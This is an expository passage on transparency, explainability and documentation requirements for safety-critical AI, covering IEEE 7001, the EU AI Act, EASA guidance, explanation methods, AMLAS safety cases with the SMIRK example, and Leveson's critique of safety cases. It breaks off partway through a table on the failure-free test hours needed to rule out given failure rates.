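IEEE (2021) describes its standard 7001 as setting "measurable, testable levels of transparency". The standard has separate levels for users, the public, certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, explain how the draft worked and give shortened versions of two of its scales, as they apply to robots:

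| Level | End users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A device that records the surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | An interactive version of the manual | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, commands and movements |
| 3 | A function that answers "why did you just do that?" | A log in a standard format that includes high-level decisions |
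| 4 | A function that answers "what would you do if…?" | A log that also includes the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools for visualising the log |

The levels for investigators build on one another, but the levels for end users do not, so a manufacturer could offer the interactive guide without a printed manual. The working group deliberately set the higher levels beyond what most products could do in 2021. IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* confirms that the published standard kept five levels for each group.

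The lowest level requires the manufacturer to give certifiers documents showing how it specified and tested the system. Higher levels can require source code and everything needed to repeat the tests, including details of where the training data came from. An assessor might find this material more useful than explanations of single outputs, because they can check the manufacturer's claims directly by repeating the tests.

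Under the draft, a system complied if it reached Level 1 for just one group, so a robot with only a user manual would qualify. Winfield and colleagues therefore call a bare statement of compliance misleading and want manufacturers to report the level for every group. They suggest using a risk assessment to choose the target levels. In their example, a company designing a cleaning robot for hospitals chooses Level 3 rather than Level 4 for investigators because the robot has few behaviours and does not learn.

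### Operators

Article 13 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that deployers, the organisations that use them, can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy, limits and foreseeable risks and, where applicable, any features that help explain its output. Under Article 14, the people who supervise the system must be able to interpret its output correctly, guard against trusting it too much, and override or stop it.

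Neither article requires an explanation of every output. A maker of diagnostic software could satisfy much of Article 13 with good instructions. It is also hard to say how much explanation is enough. An analysis cited by Leue and colleagues found the Act's provisions too abstract to yield specific measures of explainability.

The two articles do not apply directly to cars or aircraft, but Halldale lists explainability among the main elements of EASA's 2025 proposal for aviation.

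EASA's 2024 guidance is much more specific than the Act. How much explanation a pilot needs depends on the AI level:

- At Level 1A, where the landing aid only outlines the runway, existing rules on cockpit displays are enough.
- At Level 1B, the pilots need explanations to decide whether to follow its suggestions.
- At Level 2, they need them to work with a system that also acts.
- At Level 3A, a remote supervisor needs enough information to know when to override.
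- At Level 3B, nobody is operating the system, so no operator needs an explanation.

Development explainability, by contrast, applies at every level, and its depth depends mainly on how critical the system is.

For operators, EASA wants explanations to be clear, relevant, valid and available at the right time. A suggestion to break off an approach 60 metres above the ground leaves pilots a few seconds to react, so the display should show one short reason at most. They can ask for details later. EASA notes that in some urgent situations a real-time explanation has no benefit. Pilots then have to rely on what they learned about the system in training, which EASA calls "latent explainability". They also need procedures for when the aid reports low confidence or conditions outside its design limits.

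A good explanation sometimes reduces trust. If the display shows that the aid has placed the runway on a motorway, the pilots should ignore the aid. But Winfield and colleagues cite a study in which explanations made people overconfident in a model. A manufacturer should therefore test whether pilots reject more wrong suggestions with the explanation than without it, not just ask whether they like it.

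American, Canadian and British regulators applied similar ideas to clinicians and patients in the transparency principles they published for medical devices in 2024. The principles recommend communicating a device's intended use, performance, limits and, "when available", its logic. This qualifier allows for cases where a manufacturer cannot explain how a network reached its result. For the feeding-tube detector, the principles would favour telling radiologists how often it misses a tube on images from bedside X-ray machines, both in the manual and where they make the decision.

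### People affected by a decision

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people the right to have a deployer explain what role a high-risk AI system played in a decision and what the main elements of that decision were. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

The right to an explanation under Article 86 covers only the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, except critical infrastructure such as electricity and water supply. It does not cover AI that is high-risk because it is part of a regulated product. A pedestrian hit by a car, a patient whose misplaced tube went unnoticed and a passenger caught in a lift door therefore do not have this right. Someone whose emergency call got a low priority might have it, because Annex III includes systems that sort emergency calls.

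This limited scope reduces safety less than it may seem to, because an explanation given after an accident does not prevent the injury, although an injured pedestrian may need it as evidence for a claim. To protect people near a machine, information has to reach them before an accident. In the draft of IEEE 7001, the lowest level for the public requires a system to identify itself as autonomous, and higher levels add warnings and information about the data it records.

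### Accident investigators

EASA wants the landing aid's developers to provide a way to record the data needed to explain the aid's behaviour after a flight. Recording should start automatically, no later than when the aid starts operating. It should let investigators reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs and see where communication with the crew broke down. On an aircraft, data for accident investigations should be stored in a crash-resistant memory, with tools to convert them into a readable form.

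This resembles Level 2 of IEEE 7001's scale for investigators, plus the crew's interactions. EASA doesn't ask for a log of the network's reasons, which IEEE adds at Level 4. That omission may not matter much for a frozen, deterministic network, because investigators who have the exact pictures and network version can run it again and apply any explanation method, including those developed after the accident.

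An uncompressed colour picture of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels takes up about 6 megabytes, so storing ten a second for half an hour takes about 110 gigabytes. Compression would save most of that space, but it changes pixel values slightly, which might change the output of a network near its decision threshold. The manufacturer should check that the compressed pictures reproduce the original outputs.

### What explanation methods produce

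Suppose that the pedestrian detector gives a woman in low sun a score of 0.3, below the threshold of 0.5. Five common kinds of explanation would give the engineers different things:

| Method | Output | Example for the missed woman |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution, such as SHAP | A ranked list of inputs with a number for each | Glare −0.35, distance −0.15 |
| Heat map, such as Grad-CAM | A picture with the influential areas highlighted | The highlighted area is the sky, not the woman |
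| Counterfactual | A change that would alter the result | With 30 per cent less glare, the score would have passed 0.5 |
| Causal model | A diagram of causes and effects, with an equation for each link | Glare → low contrast → low score → no braking |
| Written reasoning trace | Text that the AI system produces with its decision | "Keep speed; road ahead; no obstacle" |

SHAP uses a formula from game theory for dividing a payment fairly among players. The share of input *i* is

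*φᵢ* = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

where *n* is the number of inputs, *v*(*S*) is the expected score when only the inputs in the set *S* are known, and the sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out *i*. With two inputs, this is a simple average. Suppose that the expected score is 0.8 when neither input is known, 0.5 when only the glare is known, 0.7 when only the distance is known, and 0.3 when both are. Adding glare first lowers the score by 0.3, and adding it second lowers it by 0.4, so its share is −0.35. The share of distance is −0.15, and the two add up to the whole drop of 0.5.

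Grad-CAM measures how strongly a network's output score depends on each of its image filters, then combines the filters' responses into a map. The map shows where the network found relevant information but not whether it used shape, colour or texture there. A reasoning trace is easier to read, but it may not describe the calculation that produced the decision.

#### Association and cause

The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes three kinds of question: what tends to occur together, what would happen if someone changed something, and what would have happened in a past case if something had been different. Data about what occurs together are not enough to answer the other two.

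For example, suppose that the detector misses 2 per cent of pedestrians in dry weather and 6 per cent in rain, that it rains 10 per cent of the time, and that drivers use their wipers whenever it rains and at no other time. The detector then misses pedestrians three times as often when the wipers are on. If the wipers have no effect on detection, switching them on at random times would give the same miss rate as leaving them off, 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.4 per cent. An attribution method might still rank the wipers first, but redesigning them would not reduce the miss rate.

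### Matching methods to the evidence

Priyadershi and colleagues argue that developers often choose an explanation method that cannot supply what a safety standard requires. ISO/PAS 8800 describes a chain from a triggering condition to dangerous behaviour, but SHAP produces a ranked list, which better engineering cannot turn into such a chain. They cite a review of 84 papers on self-driving cars in which SHAP was the most frequent method. In that review and another survey, they found no structural causal models at any stage of the life cycle.

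Researchers derived 19 criteria from four documents: ISO 26262, ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and AMLAS, the University of York's guidance on machine learning. The criteria belong to seven stages, from hazard identification to incident investigation. The researchers then judged how far the type of output from each of six methods could satisfy each criterion (fully, partly or not at all), regardless of how well the method was implemented.

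| Method | Satisfied | Partly satisfied | Not satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural causal model | 16 | 3 | 0 |
| Causal tracing, which follows an error back to a cause | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Counterfactual | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| SHAP | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Written reasoning trace | 3 | 9 | 7 |
| Grad-CAM | 2 | 3 | 14 |

A satisfied criterion scores 2 points and a partly satisfied one scores 1. At each stage, they compare the better of the two causal methods with the best of the other four:

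gap = (best causal score − best other score) / (2 × number of criteria)

Hazard identification has four criteria: a cause-and-effect chain, the size of the effect, control for misleading associations (like the one between wipers and misses) and a list of triggering conditions. The structural causal model scores 8 out of 8 and the best other method, counterfactuals, scores 3, a gap of 5/8, or 62.5 per cent. The researchers call a causal method necessary if the gap is at least 30 per cent. Incident investigation and data management also meet this threshold, with gaps of 50 per cent each. Lowering any single judgement by one step would not change these three verdicts. At the other four stages, causal methods have no advantage.

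#### The test on driving clips

The researchers tried three of the methods on an NVIDIA driving model, using 1,996 real clips and seven kinds of disturbance: brightness, darkness, image noise, fog, motion blur, rain and a partly blocked sensor. Each method produced the expected type of output, but the content was often poor.

In the fitted causal model, only three of the seven disturbances were causes of a change in the planned path: brightness, darkness and noise. Fog was also a cause under a less strict statistical threshold, but the other three never were. A simple comparison of each clip with and without the disturbance showed an effect for all seven.

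This comparison is stronger evidence than the paper's label of "correlational" suggests, because the researchers added the disturbances themselves and so ran a controlled experiment, the most direct way to learn what a change causes. A developer who can alter a network's inputs and run it again may not need to infer causes from observational data. This helps less with faults that arise from how the whole vehicle interacts with traffic, because nobody can repeat the same traffic with one thing changed.

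All three methods can fail together. In one case, a car was slowly approaching a stop signal when added brightness moved its planned path by 32 metres. SHAP ranked brightness eighth, the causal model identified a symptom rather than the cause, and the written reasoning did not change. The unchanged text was expected, because this case came from a search for cases where the text stayed the same. But across 19,461 disturbed cases with a large change of path, the text changed in only 48 per cent, so an engineer who relied on it as an alarm would have missed more than half of them.

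SHAP may have been at a disadvantage because the statistical model it was explaining accounted for only 12 per cent of the variation in the planned path. When the researchers tried to identify the disturbance from its later effects, they were right 30.4 per cent of the time, slightly less often than if they had always guessed the most common answer (30.8 per cent).

#### How far the result holds

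The scores depend heavily on how one reads the standards. Priyadershi and colleagues interpret references to causes in Pearl's sense, and they acknowledge that other readings would favour causal methods less. On their reading, three of the four criteria for hazard identification almost describe a causal model, so these criteria nearly guarantee it a high score. ISO/PAS 8800 requires the safety analysis to establish the causal chain, but it does not require a single tool to produce it. An engineer could draw the chain by hand, using a heat map to suggest a cause and an experiment to confirm it.

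The four researchers scored the methods themselves and have proposed that outside raters repeat the scoring. They all work for NVIDIA, which also supplied the data, and they tested three of the six methods on one driving system. These limits don't undermine the paper's more modest claim that, before choosing a method, a developer should ask whether its output is the kind of evidence the safety analysis needs.

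### What certification experts expect

Two years earlier, Fresz and colleagues interviewed 15 experts on XAI and certification from Germany, Austria and Switzerland. The experts found explanations useful for discovering errors and bias, checking whether a model was plausible and understanding data. They expected explanations to be much less useful for certification. Some thought explanations would have little influence there, because limits on measured performance matter more. Others, especially those who had used XAI successfully, wanted to use it as one piece of evidence alongside testing and formal proofs.

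Almost all the experts doubted that anyone could truly measure explainability. Different methods can give different explanations of the same decision, and some give a different explanation each time they are run. Many of the experts' projects used SHAP because it was free and easy to apply, although the experts were sceptical of its reliability.

Two of them raised a problem specific to certification. Certifiers generally assume that a manufacturer's evidence is correct, but an explanation method can produce false evidence without anyone intending to deceive. Either the manufacturer must guarantee that the explanation is correct, which is hardly possible with current methods, or the certifier must know enough about explainable AI to check how the manufacturer produced it.

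All 15 experts came from the researchers' own networks, so the interviews show what informed people thought in early 2024, but not how common each view was. TS 6254 has since provided some of the guidance they wanted on choosing a method, and Priyadershi and colleagues offer criteria for comparing methods for a particular task. Gigiu has proposed monitoring explanations over time, so that a hospital would review a model if the factors behind its warnings changed. But there is still no accepted measure of whether an explanation is good enough, and the results on the driving clips support the experts' doubts about whether explanations are correct.

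### Should critical functions exclude opaque components?

The European Cockpit Association objects to opaque AI in safety-critical roles. Some of the experts in the 2024 interviews thought AI was inappropriate for high-risk uses, and several preferred simple models that people can understand directly.

Their best argument is that without some insight into what the network has learned, engineers have to guess which conditions to test. Suppose that developers test the landing aid on 300,000 approaches, all to airports with mown grass beside the runway. If the network relies on the grass, it may pass every test and then fail at the first airport covered in snow. Heat maps of a few hundred pictures might have revealed the problem.

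Supporters of testing and monitoring reply that an explanation does not make a system fail less often. If a function's failure rate is low enough, and a monitor catches enough of the remaining errors, passengers are safe whether or not anyone understands the network. Excluding the network could lead to more deaths if the alternative is less reliable. One interviewed expert with a background in neuroscience added that people also explain their intuitive decisions after the fact, and that these explanations differ from their actual motives.

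The comparison with people is limited because every copy of a network has the same weakness, so one unexplained error can recur across a whole fleet. Pilots make different mistakes from one another, and two in a cockpit can correct each other.

Whether a developer needs an explanation depends more on how much failure is tolerable than on the general principle. If representative tests alone can show that a function is reliable enough, the developer can do without an explanation, although one may still help to find faults early. No feasible test programme can show this for a function that is allowed to fail only once in a billion flight hours. Current explanations cannot supply the missing evidence, because they may be wrong and nobody can say how much they reduce the uncertainty. It is reasonable for now to keep opaque networks out of such functions, unless another part of the system limits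 the harm.

EASA's initial limit on the assurance level of learned components is close to this position. In its 2026 summary, EASA says the level of explanation should fit "the safety and operational context" and warns that simply having a person in the loop is not enough.

A conventional guard, such as the radar monitor for the pedestrian detector, can make the choice less stark, because engineers can read and test every line of code in the part that must not fail. The car's safety would then not depend on knowing why the detector misses people in low sun, though engineers would still want to know.

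## What must be documented, and how does it become a safety argument?

An explanation of a network's output is useful as evidence only if the assessor also knows which version of the network produced the output, what data the network was trained on and how it performed in tests. Safety engineers organise these records in two ways. A standard or law can list the documents that every developer must produce, or the developer can write a safety case, which argues that one system is safe enough, and choose the documents that support the argument.

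### Prescribed documents

DO-178C, the aviation software standard, describes 22 kinds of record. The developer starts with five plans, for certification, development, verification, configuration management and quality assurance. The developer then records the requirements, design, code and test results, along with "trace data" that link them. At the end, the developer gives the authority a summary that includes any departures from the plans and any unresolved problems. For the landing aid's display software, an assessor could pick the requirement to hide the guidance above 600 metres, follow the trace data to the code and the test, and check that the released version passed.

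ISO 26262 works in a similar way for cars. Its clauses end with lists of "work products", such as the hazard analysis, the software safety requirements and the verification report. A safety case is one of the required work products, so carmakers follow both traditions.

Under Article 11 of the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must draw up technical documentation before sale and keep it up to date. The documentation must show that the system complies with the Act and give authorities and notified bodies the information they need to check this. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the minimum contents, starting with the system's purpose, version and connections to other hardware and software. The documentation must also cover the design and the reasons for it, the data, human oversight, test results, limits on performance, risk management, later changes, the standards applied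 and the plan for monitoring after sale. Like most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems, these apply directly to the feeding-tube detector but not to the pedestrian detector.

Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act shows that the provider must keep this file for ten years after the system goes on the market. Small and medium-sized companies may give the Annex IV information in a simplified way, and since July 2026 so may slightly larger companies, called "small mid-caps". Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the amendment, shows that these companies must use a Commission form and that notified bodies must accept it. The form can shorten the descriptions but should not replace the evidence, because a small company can still make a dangerous product and its file must still demonstrate compliance.

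A provider may lack some of the information. If the maker of the tube detector starts from another company's pre-trained network, Article 25 requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access the maker needs. But the Future of Life Institute's text exempts suppliers who publish components under a free and open-source licence, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. The maker could therefore build on a free image network whose developers have no duty to reveal the training images, although Annex IV requires the maker to describe the training data.

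#### Logs

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify dangerous situations and substantial modifications, monitor the product after sale, and supervise it in use. The Act lists required log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. Providers of other high-risk systems decide which events are relevant.

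*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) proposes that standards define the log format. Each entry would include the input, output, confidence and model version, and the system would synchronise its clocks and detect tampering. For the tube detector, an entry might give the time, the type of X-ray machine, the network's version and score, and whether it flagged the image. Without the version number, an investigator could not tell whether the old network or the retrained one had missed a tube.

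Providers must keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. That minimum is short for a medical device. If a hospital's annual review finds that the detector missed several tubes ten months earlier, a provider that kept logs for only six months could no longer reconstruct what happened.

### Model cards and datasheets

Machine learning developers had already started to write shorter documents of their own. In 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the datasheet, which describes why and how a data set's creators collected it, what it contains, how they cleaned and labelled it, and who maintains it. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed a similar document for models in 2019, the model card, which summarises what a model is for, how well it performs for different groups and where people should not use it.

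The table compares both with DO-178C, the AI Act and AMLAS, a method for building safety cases for machine learning. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues developed AMLAS at the University of York and published it in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021).

| Subject | DO-178C | AI Act | AMLAS | Model card or datasheet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use | System overview in the certification plan | Intended purpose | Descriptions of the system and its environment | Intended uses and uses to avoid |
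| Data provenance | Nothing on training data | Origin, selection, labelling and cleaning | Data generation log | Who collected the data, how and why |
| Training | Nothing | Methods, design choices and reasons | Model development log | Type of model and a short description |
| Test results | Tests and results, traced to requirements | Measures, test logs and signed reports | Internal, independent and integration test results | Performance overall and by group |
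| Known limits | Unresolved problems in the final summary | Expected accuracy and foreseeable risks | Erroneous behaviour log | Caveats |
| Changes | Configuration and problem records | Planned changes and those made later | The deployment stage again for each update | Version and date |
| Logs in use | Nothing | Automatic records of events | Monitoring of inputs, outputs and assumptions | Nothing |

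A datasheet comes close to what the AI Act requires on data, and Annex IV uses the word. It can also reveal serious problems. Hawkins and colleagues describe a model for detecting acute kidney failure that doctors would use for both men and women, although 93.6 per cent of its training data came from men. In another study they cite, three eye specialists labelled the same images by majority vote and then by discussing their disagreements. The same model made 30 per cent fewer errors with the labels from the discussions. A datasheet therefore needs enough detail to distinguish the two sets of labels, which "three specialists labelled each image" would not do.

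Model cards cover intended use and known limits well but are not sufficient as safety evidence. A card for the tube detector might list a detection rate of 90 per cent for misplaced tubes, and 89 per cent on images from bedside machines. It would not establish whether 89 per cent is enough, identify the hazard that figure relates to, or describe what protects the patient when the software misses a tube. It would also lack the test records an assessor needs to check the figures. A developer can use the card to summarise the technical file but not to replace it.

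### From documents to an argument

An auditor can check every document a standard requires and still not find an explanation of why those documents show that the system is safe. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* points out that the standard leaves this argument implicit. That works as long as the product resembles those the committee had in mind, but it becomes a problem when one of the standard's basic assumptions no longer holds, for example that safety functions are simple and do not have to interpret a complex scene.

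A safety case makes the argument explicit. Under ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026, the international standard on assurance cases, it needs a top-level claim, a systematic argument for the claim, the underlying evidence and the assumptions. The paper on auditing gives the example of an infrared camera that checks whether a worker is in a dangerous area. The argument assumes that the camera can detect the worker's body heat through their clothes. Once the supplier documents this assumption, the factory can restrict what people wear near the machine. A supplier working from a general list of documents might never record it.

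Suppliers, manufacturers and operators need different top-level claims. The camera's supplier might claim that the detection is correct under stated conditions. The machine's manufacturer might claim that the machine is safe for its intended use, and the factory operating it might claim that it is safe in that building. The manufacturer can use the supplier's safety case as evidence, but must show that its machine meets the supplier's conditions.

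ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026 specifies what a safety case must contain but not how convincing it must be, so a case with a weak argument can still have every required part. UL 4600, the American standard for autonomous vehicles, requires a safety case and also lists topics and common mistakes that the case must address. Some entries are mandatory, while others allow justified exceptions. This makes the standard partly a checklist, but it doesn't prescribe the answers. For example, a developer must explain how the vehicle copes with objects it can't recognise, but can choose the technical solution.

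### Goal Structuring Notation

Long safety cases are hard to follow in ordinary prose, so many developers draw them as diagrams in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). Each shape has a fixed meaning:

| Element | Shape | Purpose | Example for a pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | Makes a claim | The detector finds pedestrians within 50 metres |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | Explains how smaller claims support a larger one | Consider performance and robustness separately |
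| Solution | Circle | Points to the evidence | Results of tests on new pictures |
| Context | Rounded rectangle | Defines terms or limits the claim | Clear daytime weather, at up to 70 km/h |
| Assumption | Oval marked A | States something the argument takes as true | The hazard analysis is correct |
| Justification | Oval marked J | Gives the reason for a choice | Formal proofs are not yet practical for this network |

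Arrows lead from each claim down to the strategy and smaller claims that support it, and eventually to evidence. A diamond under an element means the developer still has to complete that branch.

The context matters as much as the claim. A test can support or refute "The detector misses pedestrians within 50 metres in no more than 7 per cent of pictures taken in clear daytime weather", but "The detector finds pedestrians" is false for any real detector, since all of them miss someone eventually. The diagram helps an assessor see which claims have no support, but the assessor still has to read the test report to judge whether the evidence in a circle is any good.

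### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS tells developers what evidence to produce while they build a learned component, and supplies a GSN pattern for each part of the argument.

| Stage | What the developer does | Main outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Decides which of the system's safety requirements the learned component must meet | Safety requirements for the component |
| 2. Safety requirements | Turns them into measurable requirements and validates these through expert review or simulation | Machine learning safety requirements and validation results |
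| 3. Data management | Specifies, collects and checks the data | Data requirements and their justification, three data sets, a generation log and validation results |
| 4. Model learning | Trains several candidates and selects one | The model, a development log and internal test results |
| 5. Verification | Has the model tested independently on new data, or proves some of its properties | Verification results and a log of the methods |
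| 6. Deployment | Installs the model in the system and tests it in realistic scenarios | An erroneous behaviour log and integration test results |

Each stage also produces its own section of the safety argument. Developers may have to return to an earlier stage. For example, if the detector performs badly in bright sunlight, they may have to collect more pictures (stage 3) or change the requirements (stage 2).

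Developers train the model on one of the three data sets in stage 3 and test candidate models on another. The third, the verification data, stays hidden from them until they have chosen a model. Hawkins and colleagues want the people who collect it to look for realistic ways to make the model fail, such as fog combined with ice and an oncoming car on the wrong side of the road. If the developers saw these pictures, they could train the model to handle them without fixing the more general weakness.

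AMLAS covers only the learned component, mainly when developers train it on labelled data before release. It takes as given the system's safety requirements, including the acceptable level of risk. As with ISO/PAS 8800, an error in that level would undermine all the work that follows.

### A safety case for a pedestrian detector

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete AMLAS safety case, published with its code and data. SMIRK is an automatic braking system that runs only in a simulator. When its radar detects an object that the car will reach in less than four seconds, a neural network checks whether the camera image shows a pedestrian. A second network, part of what the researchers call a safety cage, rejects detections that don't resemble the training data, so the car doesn't brake for a traffic cone. The conditions are easy: a country road in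 clear daylight, with the sun overhead, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

The top claim is that the pedestrian recognition component meets its safety requirements under these conditions. A simplified version of the argument has three subclaims:

| Subclaim | Document behind it | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The data are good enough to train and test the detector | Data validation results | Pedestrians appear at distances of 10 to 100 metres and in many positions in the picture |
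| The detector meets its requirements on new data | Verification results | It missed pedestrians in 3.2 per cent of pictures within 50 metres, and the limit is 7 per cent |
| It still meets them inside the car | Integration test results | The car braked without delay in all 25 pedestrian scenarios and never braked for a simple shape such as a cone |

#### The gap behind the average

An assessor who looked beyond the average would find a serious gap under the second subclaim. Something partly hid the pedestrian in 1,031 of the verification pictures, and SMIRK missed the pedestrian in 226 of them, or 22 per cent. This hardly affects the average, because only about one picture in 200 shows a partly hidden pedestrian. SMIRK could have missed all 1,031 and still had a miss rate of about 4 per cent within 50 metres, well below the limit.

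Borg and colleagues record the problem in the erroneous behaviour log but still conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements, including the requirement that the detector perform as required in every situation within its operating conditions. An assessor could ask for a separate limit for partly hidden pedestrians, or for evidence that they come fully into view early enough for the car to stop.

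The safety cage needs a better justification too. It raised the number of pictures in which the detector missed pedestrians within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927, while reducing false detections within 80 metres from 330 to 23. This trade-off may be reasonable, because a driver has more chance to correct a miss than a false alarm. However, the argument covers only how each type of error compares with its own limit, not whether the cage reduces the total risk.

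#### Where the limits came from

Some of the limits are also questionable. SMIRK must identify pedestrians within 80 metres with an accuracy of 93 per cent. The researchers took that figure from an example in AMLAS, where Hawkins and colleagues offer examples only as clarification. The SMIRK team then checked the figure in a feasibility study and system tests, which can show that a detector reaches 93 per cent but not that 93 per cent is safe enough.

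Another requirement allows SMIRK to miss a pedestrian more than once in at most 1 per cent of five-picture sequences, but the test report uses a limit of 3 per cent. SMIRK's result of 2.3 per cent therefore meets the limit in the report and fails the requirement. One of the limits may be a mistake, but an assessor who traced the result back to the requirement would find the discrepancy in minutes.

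#### What the simulator leaves out

The integration tests have a similar weakness. In two of the 25 pedestrian scenarios, the car hit the person. In one, the pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car hit them at almost its full speed of 16 metres per second. The test still counted as a success because SMIRK only had to start braking. Perhaps no braking system could have prevented that collision, but a reader who saw only "25 out of 25" would probably assume that the car hit nobody.

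All the pictures and driving tests came from the same simulator, which contains only what programmers add to it. The researchers tested false alarms with cones, boxes, spheres and similar shapes, so the results provide little evidence about false alarms caused by dogs, bins or shadows. AMLAS requires evidence that the test environment represents the real one, but doesn't develop this part of the argument further.

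Bloomfield and colleagues had already found such evidence hard to produce. Their virtual simulator for a self-driving golf cart could not process the data fast enough, and its timing varied between runs, so they could not repeat a test exactly. They had also cut the simulated laser scanner's view to 15 degrees on either side to save time. Many of the problems concerned the test equipment rather than the neural network, and they concluded that even results that matched expectations were hard to trust.

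SMIRK is a research demonstrator and is not proposed for use in a real car. Outsiders can find these gaps because its full safety case is public, whereas most manufacturers show theirs only to an assessor.

### Templates for generative AI and agents

SMIRK stays fixed between releases, and a person can decide whether a picture contains a pedestrian. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that safety cases need a different structure for generative AI and for agents, which carry out tasks themselves. Developers discover many of these systems' abilities only after training, and there may be no agreed right answer to test against. If a system relies on another company's language model, that company may change the model without warning.

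The researchers propose reusable templates. A developer first chooses a type of claim, which may assert a property, set a constraint or concern a capability. The developer can then argue for the claim by demonstrating it directly, comparing the system with another, explaining causes, assessing risk or appealing to a norm. These types of argument can overlap. The researchers also sort evidence into seven families, including experiments, expert judgement, formal methods and data from use.

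Four patterns combine these parts to address recurring problems: abilities that emerge during testing, tasks with no known right answer, updates, and decisions that depend on a risk threshold. For example, an ambulance service might want a language model to suggest how urgent each emergency call is. Experts may disagree about the correct priority, so the developer could argue that the model makes dangerous mistakes no more often than the current staff do. The evidence might include the model's performance on past calls with known outcomes and a trial in which staff do not see its suggestions.

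Such comparisons need care because the existing service may never have been shown to be safe enough. If staff underrate 4 per cent of urgent calls, a model that underrates 3.9 per cent passes the comparison. The model may also underrate calls from patients whom staff assess correctly, such as people with strong accents. A developer would therefore also need to compare results for separate groups of patients and set an absolute limit on the share of urgent calls underrated.

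Lee and colleagues also describe software that updates a safety case automatically after each round of testing, with a separate tool for assessors and a registry for approved cases. This could keep the evidence current, but updating the figures would not fix a flawed argument. For SMIRK, the software might have updated the average miss rate after every retraining without anyone noticing the problem with partly hidden pedestrians. Bisconti and Galisai suggest that the provider decide in advance which changes require a new evaluation. The change control plans for medical devices already work similarly.

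A common template would make cases easier to compare. Bisconti and Galisai want European standards to include one, along with a shared vocabulary, so that assessors can understand and challenge the reasoning. There is little evidence so far that the new templates work for safety-critical systems, because the case study concerns an AI system that helps a government evaluate tenders. Its errors can be costly and unfair but are unlikely to injure anyone.

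### Do safety cases invite confirmation bias?

Nancy Leveson, an MIT professor who studies accidents in complex systems, has a more basic objection. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argues that people trying to show that a system is safe are prone to confirmation bias. They tend to look for evidence that supports this conclusion and to overlook or explain away evidence against it. She thinks engineers should instead try to show that the system is unsafe, which is the purpose of a hazard analysis.

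The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod's safety case had not identified the danger. In 2009, an independent review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared the case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work largely as paperwork to confirm this.

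The SMIRK case shows how the same bias could arise without bad faith. Three of its authors reviewed the system tests together and concluded that the safety requirements had been met. They had documented the weakness with partly hidden pedestrians, but it did not change their conclusion.

Independent assessment is one of three main remedies that supporters of safety cases offer. UL 4600 requires it, ISO 26262 requires more independence at higher integrity levels, and AMLAS ties the independence of verification to how critical the model is. But the Nimrod case had an independent adviser, and Haddon-Cave found that the adviser had also failed to do its job. An assessor needs enough time and expertise to check the evidence, and must be free to reject the case without losing the client.

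Developers can also record counter-evidence by writing down what might make each claim false, then answering each doubt or leaving it visibly open. SMIRK's case could have listed "the average may hide poor performance on partly hidden pedestrians" directly under the claim about miss rates, where it would have been harder to ignore than in a separate log. UL 4600 extends this idea to vehicles in use through safety performance indicators, which are measurements tied to particular claims. For the claim that the camera rarely misses people, the indicator could be the number of people whom only the radar detects, and a count above a set limit would show that the claim was wrong.

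The third remedy is to state how confident the developer is in each claim. AMLAS marks points in the argument where the developer must separately justify confidence in the data or the training. Some engineers would go further and use numbers. If an argument needs three independent subclaims and the developer is 95 per cent confident in each, the confidence that all three are true is 0.95³, or about 86 per cent. With ten subclaims it falls to about 60 per cent. This is a useful warning about long arguments, but the result looks more precise than it is when the inputs vary in quality. Statistics can support 95 per cent confidence in a measured miss rate, while confidence that a simulator represents real roads is mostly a matter of judgement.

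Leveson's objection is strongest when a company writes the safety case after finishing the design, because by then it has a strong incentive to defend what it has built. The objection is weaker when engineers start the case early and use the gaps in it to decide what to test. Prescribed lists have a similar problem, since people may stop looking for hazards once they have completed every document. For machine learning, no list is yet complete enough to make an argument unnecessary. Companies can apply the most useful part of Leveson's advice within a safety case by assigning some engineers to try to prove the top claim false while the design can still change.

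## How much does conformity show about safety?

Conformity shows that a developer has done the work a standard requires. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows less, because it covers the organisation rather than the product. The most direct evidence of safety would be a long period of use without a dangerous failure, but for the strictest targets that period would be longer than any developer can wait.

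### The arithmetic of testing

If failures are independent and occur at a constant average rate of *λ* per hour, the probability of *n* hours without a failure is e^(−*λn*). This falls to 5 per cent when *λn* is about 3. After *n* hours without a failure, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/*n* per hour.

| Failure rate to rule out, per hour | Failure-free hours needed | One unit running continuously | 1,000 units running continuously |
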